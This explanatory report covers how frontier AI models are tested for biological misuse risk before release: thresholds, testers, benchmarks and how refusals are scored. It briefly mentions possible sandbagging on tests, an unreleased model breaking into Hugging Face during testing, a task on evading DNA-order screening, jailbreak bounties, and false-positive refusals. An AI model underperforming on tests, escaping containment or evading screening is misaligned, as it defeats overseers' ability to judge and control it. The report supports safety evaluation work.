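# Testing frontier AI models for biological risk before release, and whether it makes developers remove harmful behaviour

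## What is tested before a frontier model is released, and who tests it?

Developers test a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time) before releasing it. Some of the tests concern biological misuse, the deliberate use of a model to help cause harm with a biological agent such as a virus, bacterium or toxin. Testers check whether the model could help a person do this, and whether the protections around the model would stop that person. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such tests. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom also examine some frontier models before release, as do a few independent organisations that specialise in biosecurity.

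### Capability, willingness and safeguards

A tester may measure a model's capability, its willingness, or whether its safeguards stop misuse. Capability is the best the model can do on a task when nothing holds it back. Willingness refers only to behaviour, meaning how readily the model complies with a request. In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get harmful help from the finished product, with all its filters in place, as a determined attacker would.

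A test result on a model's capability, its willingness to answer or its safeguards is a poor guide to the others. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a standardised test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends, developed in partnership with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested the capability of roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best right about 67% of the time. Scale also looked at willingness and found that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Neither result shows how well a developer's product, with its filters running, would withstand an attacker.

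### Refusals, classifiers and versions without them

The safeguards come in two forms, which a harmless example can illustrate. Suppose librarians decide that their chat assistant must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and a reader asks it who the murderer is.

In a *model-level refusal*, the model itself declines to answer because its developer trained it to. This behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is copied along with the model. A *system-level classifier* is a separate program that screens requests and answers and can block them. In the library example, it would read the question and the draft reply, and block any reply that names a culprit. The librarians can change or switch off the classifier without changing the model.

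A *safeguards-off variant*, which developers also call "helpful-only" or "railfree", is a version of the model given to testers with the refusals, the classifiers or both removed. Suppose a tester asks who the murderer is in a mystery novel, and the public version refuses to answer. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that question, but not whether the model could have answered it. If the safeguards-off variant names the murderer, the tester learns that the model can give the answer and that only the safeguards were blocking it. If the variant gives the wrong name, the model probably can't give the answer, although a better question might still have drawn it out.

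Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. A teacher preparing a class on the novel has a good reason to ask about the ending, but the assistant refuses her too. Her blocked request is a false positive. Testers therefore measure how a model responds to safe requests as well as how often it refuses harmful ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, which SecureBio attributes to combining model-level and system-level safeguards.

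### From training to release

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Testers often work on checkpoints because the final model is not ready, so the version they examine may differ from the one released. When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to several and reported on one that it understood to be representative of the launch candidate, though an outside tester has to rely on the developer's word for this.

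The developer's own teams test the model throughout the process. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes a typical process with two stages. A capability assessment examines how dangerous the model could be, and a mitigations assessment examines whether the safeguards reduce that danger enough. OpenAI ran its full set of pre-release safety evaluations on GPT-5.5. It also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and added red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology, in which people probe the model as an adversary would. Not every product repeats all of these tests. For example, OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro.

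Outside tests can feed into either stage. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they can confirm a developer's claims, bring in methods the developer did not choose, and supply expertise it lacks. Developers are likely to need outside expertise in biology, since an AI company may employ few virologists.

After testing, the developer compares the results with the capability thresholds in its policy, which are levels of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. Reaching a threshold does not normally stop a release, but it raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet. For example, OpenAI recently found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology for life-science research, met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability but not its "Critical" one. The company's Safety Advisory Group then approved the plan for safeguards,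 which allowed the release to go ahead.

The developer publishes a system card with the model, a report on its abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer decides how much detail to include. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, so that readers could learn what each test measured, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the decision. Several of these researchers work at evaluation organisations, including SecureBio.

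Full disclosure is not the aim, however, because a detailed account of how a model fails could help the wrong reader. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the material by who should see it:

- The public should normally get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations.
- Trusted experts and agencies may also see the fully specified threat models and the detailed analysis.
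- Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit stay with those responsible for fixing them, at least until they have done so or a set time has passed.

These are general recommendations, and an alarming result can move an item into a more restricted tier. When a passage in a system card gives little detail, the reason may be caution, reluctance to disclose or a limited test, and readers often cannot tell which from the card alone.

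Testing continues after release. OpenAI pays outside researchers who find a general method of getting past its safeguards, known as a universal jailbreak, that works on a fixed set of biosafety challenges. In 2026 it raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious activity, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that are unavailable in the public version.

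### Who does the testing

The developer's staff have the best access to the model. They can examine every checkpoint, the training data and the classifiers, and can repeat a test whenever the model changes, but they work for a company that wants to release it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this as a reason for testing by governments and other third parties, whose findings carry more weight when they have no stake in the outcome. The institute also calls evaluations a critical part of "incentivising best efforts at improving safety", meaning that they can influence how companies behave as well as measure risk.

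In the United States the government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI go back to August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), set out the terms:

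- CAISI can evaluate models before they are publicly available, and again after release.
- Developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
- Officials from other parts of government may join in, and a group of interagency experts, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by subject, so it does not measure how much biology testing the centre has done. The agreements are meant to encourage product improvements, which NIST described as voluntary.

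By October 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which Congress had begun to ask about in August. Two former officials anonymously told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If the centre does not publish, outsiders cannot check what it found or what a developer did about it.

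The British counterpart, UK AISI, began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in February 2025, when ministers shifted its focus towards security risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Since July 2026 it has belonged to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. As of February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. It also builds Inspect, an open-source platform that companies, governments and academics can use to run standardised safety tests.

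SecureBio, an outside tester that is not part of a government or a developer, has tested several OpenAI models before release and publishes its terms. It follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom of analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

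Under its published principles, SecureBio tests snapshots as close as possible to the version that users will get, and also asks for snapshots without safety filters or safety training. Developers may not provide these, so SecureBio discloses which configurations it had and states in its public report when its access was too limited for a sound judgement. OpenAI's biological content filter, a system-level classifier, was off throughout SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5, but turning it off would not by itself remove refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.

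SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others. It discloses which companies pay, and no payment may depend on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

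SecureBio keeps some test tasks entirely private, forbids companies to train on any of its tasks, and reports scores as summary statistics so that developers cannot tune a model to particular questions. This keeps later scores meaningful, but a developer with a poor score learns only that there is a problem in some area. It gets no list of items to correct and has to find the cause itself.

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)* says outside evaluation typically happens when companies opt in, or when they commission and pay for it. Its review of the field lists restricted information, very short deadlines and disputes over publication. The Associated Press likewise noted that the large companies can limit an evaluator's access or stop using its services. Terms like SecureBio's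 address some of this by making any limits on access and time public, but they cannot require a company to let evaluators in.

### Why biology

Biology is treated separately in this testing partly because its knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts and methods serve good and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in a Financial Times report, published by The Irish Times as *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026), that information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A developer that removed everything with a possible harmful use would lose much of what makes the model valuable to medicine. The wording of a question also may not reveal who is asking.

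The harm could also be very large. Several people who work on biological risk told the newspaper they worry that AI could lower the barriers for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Unlike sarin, a contagious agent could spread from the people first exposed to others. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests in virology and other fields, thought a serious incident was possible within a year. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk, though he thought both scientists and policymakers were unprepared for it.

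Testers can measure a model's skill at hacking by building a simulated network and letting the model attack it from beginning to end. No one can run the equivalent test in biology, because it would require a person to make a weapon. "You can't test biology end to end", said Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, and even much more limited studies are often impossible or inadvisable on safety grounds. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, added that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Testers therefore mostly examine parts of the problem. They set written questions, ask experts to probe the model, and run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. They then have to infer from the results how much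 the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

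## How do developers decide which biological risks count and when a model has crossed a line?

Testers can examine only parts of the problem, so they need a clear idea of the harm they are looking for. Developers describe it in a threat model, which covers who might cause the harm, what an AI model would add to that person's abilities, and how severe the outcome would be. They then set their capability thresholds at the point where a model would make that harm meaningfully more likely.

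### Building a threat model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the model's help to the severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
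- Severe: the harm would reach the level defined above.
- Net new: people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or no feasible measure could stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities together, but prioritizes the biological tests because the potential harm is greater. It does not track nuclear weapons in the same way. Building them would take scarce materials and classified expertise, and OpenAI says it cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

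The developer also decides which actors to worry about. OpenAI's first concern is a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. If a model helped novices, many more people could attempt an attack with a known agent, so attacks would become more likely and more frequent. Its second concern is an expert who uses a model to develop a new threat. Far fewer people could do this, but OpenAI thinks the result could kill millions. In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026).

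The developer needs a baseline to judge what the model adds. Suppose a student can answer 10 of 100 exam questions with a search engine, and each new model lets her answer two more. Each model seems only slightly better than the one before it, but with the tenth she can answer 30 questions, three times as many as with the search engine. Comparing every model with the same baseline makes this total gain visible. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses those of 2023.

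Anthropic's report also shows how a threat model shapes safeguards. The company consulted several outside parties, including Deloitte and SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. It concluded that a non-expert would need substantial help from the model, asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on stopping attacks that reliably get past the safeguards across a whole subject, because an attacker who got one useful answer would still need many more.

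This reasoning could be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without the model, and that its protection was weaker against threats needing only a little help. It provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. It also said that there were no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk. OpenAI likewise said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and cannot definitively predict misuse.

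### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for help with known weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's wording below is from April 2025, and the company was still using both thresholds in November 2026. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". The CB-1 wording follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The CB-2 wording follows *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies. Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level", and its row follows the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

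| Threshold | What the model could do | Actor assumed | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Robust safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous novel threat, or use connected equipment to complete the whole process without a person | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second | Safeguards during development, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
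| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | For Mythos Preview: classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon | A group without such specialists | Assessment in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models |
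| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | A documented safety argument, which a company governance body must find adequate before general release |

High and CB-1 describe nearly the same situation. The upper thresholds differ more, because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by automating the work even if it invents nothing new. Google DeepMind's level does not separate known weapons from novel ones. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if the companies agree on what it can do. None of the companies defines words such as "significantly" or "meaningful" numerically, so each must interpret them when applying its threshold.

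A developer can still release a model that crosses the upper threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company's first Critical designation in any category. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards. It has kept its later GPT-6.2 models at High for biology.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, overseen by a board committee.

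The scores inform this decision but don't settle it. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The Safety Advisory Group also considers how reliable each test is.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how developers score its refusals. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer biology questions and is available only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, just under the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct, in case safety training was hiding what the model knew, and this raised it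 to 85.0%. With that adjustment the model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the model's High classification.

The Critical threshold is harder to turn into a score than the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the two levels of biological capability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The test is relevant to the automation part of the Critical threshold, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

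### When a developer cannot rule it out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer treats the threshold as reached and applies the matching safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model falls short.

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) announced that the company was releasing the model with ASL-3 measures as a precaution. These included narrowly targeted measures against weapons-related misuse and stronger security against theft of the model. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covered significant help to people with a basic scientific education, much as CB-1 does now. Anthropic applied the safeguards to models that had crossed this threshold and to models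 for which it had not ruled that out.

OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can use outside tools and data to carry out tasks. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it activated the High safeguards anyway. OpenAI later gave the same explanation for GPT-5's reasoning model.

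The argument for the rule is that wrongly leaving the safeguards off could do far more harm than applying them unnecessarily. Unnecessary safeguards mean spending money and blocking some legitimate questions, but a model without safeguards it needs may give dangerous help to a great many people before anyone notices.

The rule also makes system cards harder to interpret, because "treated as High" can describe both a model that leaves only slight doubt about whether it is below the threshold and one that is far beyond it. Precaution is easier at the lower threshold, where the developer may already have safeguards from an earlier model. At OpenAI's Critical level, the same doubt could mean stopping development.

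OpenAI faced that choice in cybersecurity in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused work on Astra after finding that the model might meet the Critical threshold. The formal designation came after further tests. OpenAI has therefore acted on a possible crossing of the upper threshold too, though not yet because of biology results.

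In more recent biology decisions, developers have expressed less doubt about the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to have "likely crossed" CB-1 and put the catastrophic risk in that category at "very low but not negligible". These judgements are compatible because the first concerns what the model can do and the second concerns how likely a catastrophe is with the safeguards in place. OpenAI was still "treating" its three GPT-5.6 models as High. In November 2026, it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both "meet" the High threshold, in a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

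The remaining doubt concerns the Critical threshold. Several pieces of evidence suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is below it:

- Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw ideas for new threats from a safeguards-off variant. Turner quotes their verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts in creative or novel ways.
- SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step change in biological capability.
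- thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating, but was not confident that they didn't. He was concerned that a model might recognise a test and underperform.

OpenAI asked the experts to use brief, open-ended prompts, to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. But the Critical threshold is about what an expert could develop with the model, and an expert would ask more precise questions. The result is therefore some evidence that the model would not give a beginner a new idea, but much weaker evidence about what it could help an expert develop.

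### How the policies have changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic describes the policy's central principle as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The version in force in May 2025 allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was sufficiently far below the existing thresholds, or if it had passed one and the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

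Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic explained the change by noting that models were little more than chat programs in 2023 but could now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own. It expected more risks to emerge as models gained new capabilities.

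The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. Because the decision is left to the company's judgement at the time, outsiders can criticise a decision to continue but have less basis for calling it a breach of the policy.

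OpenAI has loosened its conditions for release as well. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it removed that level from its framework and allowed the release of High models with sufficient safeguards. It also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it does the following:

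- confirms rigorously that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin links this to the doubts about Astra's cybersecurity capability and to an incident during testing in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. The company also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These changes followed failures in cybersecurity and containment, but the reviews apply to the model as a whole.

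### Can a developer move its own threshold?

Critics object that developers, who write their own thresholds, can change one when a model comes close to it. One case partly supports this objection. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill and access. Anthropic described the revision as minor and activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The biological threshold stayed the same, but the safeguards that came with it had become easier to provide.

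A year later, on 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas, CB-2 previously covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout a project. Anthropic presented this as a clarification that better matched the threat it had in mind. On a plain reading, though, the new test is harder to meet, because a model might save a competent team months of work and still be unable to replace a world-leading specialist.

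Developers reply that thresholds have to follow the evidence, and this is a serious argument. They wrote the early versions of their policies before anyone had much experience of testing for these risks, and some requirements proved impractical. For example, Anthropic at first required a safety margin based on how much more computing power a model would need to become dangerous, but later found that it could not predict this with confidence. Keeping the rule would have meant claiming a precision it did not have. Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as when Anthropic added the threshold for state programmes.

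The reply justifies revision in general, but each change needs its own justification. A developer makes a stronger case when it publishes the new evidence along with the new wording, shows exactly what has changed, and makes the change well before a model approaches the threshold. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a change log, but thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log was incomplete and readers shouldn't rely on it.

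Outside scrutiny has increased a little. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. But the developers still write the thresholds and can change them, so anyone comparing two system cards needs to check which version of the policy each one used. Anthropic, for example, used different definitions of CB-2 in April and June 2026.

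## How is a model's biological capability measured?

Testers measure what a model can do in biology in three main ways. They give it written benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked in a fixed way. They set it tasks that require using software tools on a computer, and they ask expert biologists to question it in open-ended sessions. SecureBio used all three methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

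### Written benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's main benchmark, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Many require the model to work out why an experiment went wrong, and some include images. The test covers tacit knowledge, which people usually learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. It focuses on methods that could be used for good or harm, and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

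High scores are difficult on multiple-response questions because the model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. If a question lists five statements and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get the whole question right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. A score of 50% therefore shows much more ability than it would on a test that marked each statement separately.

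Scores need a human baseline for this reason. SecureBio gives its questions to specialists with PhD-level knowledge, whose baseline on the VCT is 21.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who took the test and every model SecureBio had tested before. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts.

SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 three other written benchmarks, all text-only. The last column of the table lists models that scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

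| Benchmark | Skill tested | GPT-5.5's score | Questions GPT-5.5 refused | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical work with pathogens of particular concern for misuse | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
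| World Class Bio (WCB) | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, which each refused about 16% |

World Class Bio has 96 questions, which the model answers in its own words. SecureBio marks each answer against a rubric, which lists the points the answer must contain and the errors it must avoid. The model can't get hints from a list of options, as it might in a multiple-response test, but its score depends on how well the experts wrote the rubric.

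SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" of experts on all four benchmarks, based on the share of experts it outscored. This comparison is weaker than it may appear because experts often answer only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions. The percentile also reflects only test performance, and a virologist's job includes a lot that written questions don't cover.

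Written benchmarks are easy to repeat. SecureBio asks a model each question at least ten times and averages the results, which reduces the effect of a lucky answer. It can also run the same questions on every new model. SecureBio keeps some tests private, including the MBCT, the HPCT and World Class Bio.

### Tasks for agents

Answering questions about a task is easier than doing it, so testers also run the model as an agent, a system that can search the web, write and run code, and use specialised software over many steps. They grade what the agent produces, often with a program that checks whether the result works.

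ABC-Bench, one of the agent benchmarks in the SecureBio assessment of GPT-5.5, has three tasks: planning a DNA order that a supplier could make, getting around the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three and beat the median human expert, but did not set a record on any. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes lost marks for simple mistakes, such as wrongly indented code.

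A second benchmark, ABLE, has nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised AI tools on a protein design problem. SecureBio had expert baselines for only three of them. GPT-5.5 also had high refusal rates on most of the tasks, although it had answered nearly every question on the written benchmarks. It performed about as well as other leading models on the runs it did not refuse, but there were too few of those runs to support a firm conclusion.

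ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. A score of 100% means the agent's version works as well as the original. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, averaged 82% when SecureBio tested it.

A high score on an agent task does not always mean that the model has found something useful to an attacker. The railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record on a task about evading DNA screening by reliably finding a known approach, but SecureBio judged that this approach would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out. The score alone does not show this, so a person still has to judge how practical an answer is.

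### Sessions with expert biologists

Fixed tests cover only what their designers thought to include. In an open-ended session, an expert can follow up on an interesting answer, challenge a doubtful one, or ask about unpublished work.

Three PhD biologists on SecureBio's staff, with a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience in virology and microbiology, spent about 22 hours in total questioning two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. They tested how readily the model would answer high-risk questions and how much it knew about dual-use subjects. They compared it informally with GPT-5.4 and with earlier models they had examined in the same way.

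One expert described a set of samples and a research aim from a real project and asked the model what to do next. The model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in the actual follow-up study. It then correctly interpreted two figures from that study, more fully than GPT-5.4 had. The study was still unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. This is a single case, but it is better evidence of scientific reasoning than a correct answer to a textbook question.

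In the sessions, GPT-5.5 also sometimes misread a publication and made claims that the paper did not support. When the expert asked further questions, the model repeated the false conclusion until the expert pointed out the mistake. A specialist would probably notice such an error, but a novice might build on it.

Refusals made the results harder to interpret. The model declined to answer so often that two of the three experts had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge in their own virological specialities. It tended to give general direction but not practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from advice about where a project could get stuck and which direction to take. This possible benefit matters for the thresholds that assume an expert user.

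Sessions like these have no score and no human baseline, and another group of experts might ask different questions and reach a different conclusion. For example, SecureBio's experts examined the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although it still needed human judgement. This was their professional opinion, and they had not run an uplift study to check it.

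Experts can also score a large set of written answers on fixed scales, which makes their judgements easier to compare. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, using the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts. They chose prompts that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools, so the choice of prompts already included a comparison with existing resources.

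The researchers ran the prompts through one unnamed open-source model and took steps to limit its refusals, but it still refused about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations then rated 942 of its answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public. The specialists also estimated how likely a user would be to accept each answer.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of risk. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. Nearly 88% scored at least 6 for accuracy, so a test that marked answers only as right or wrong would probably have made the model look alarming. But only 10% scored at least 6 on all three scales, and 1% at least 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

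They also reported that 47.6% of answers were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. But when they broke this measure down into nine subject categories, the figure was at least 75% in every one. An overall percentage cannot be lower than that of every category it includes, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The breakdown for answers that passed on all three scales does agree with the overall figure of 10%. The pilot covered a single model in 2025, so it is better evidence about the method than about current models.

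### How refusals change the score

A model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly, so testers have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 of the 100 questions on a test and gets 24 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 24% if the tester counts refusals as wrong, but its refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the refused questions, is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

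Neither figure is the model's true ability. The raw score counts all 60 refused questions as wrong, but the model is unlikely to have got every one of them wrong if it got most of the others right. The corrected score is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the refused questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. The model's true score would be 39% if it could have answered only 15 of the 60 correctly, and 72% if it could have answered 48.

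In general, if a model gets *c* questions right out of *N* and refuses *r*, the two scores are:

- raw score = *c* / *N*
- refusal-corrected score = *c* / (*N* − *r*)

The true score could be anywhere from *c* / *N* to (*c* + *r*) / *N*, or from 24% to 84% in the example. The range is narrower when the model refuses fewer questions. GPT-5.5 refused so few questions on the HPCT that its raw and corrected scores were almost the same. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score, but it refused more than 90% of the test, so that score is based on fewer than one question in ten and does not show that Opus 4 knew more than GPT-5.5. On its charts, SecureBio fades the result of any model that refused more than a quarter of a test.

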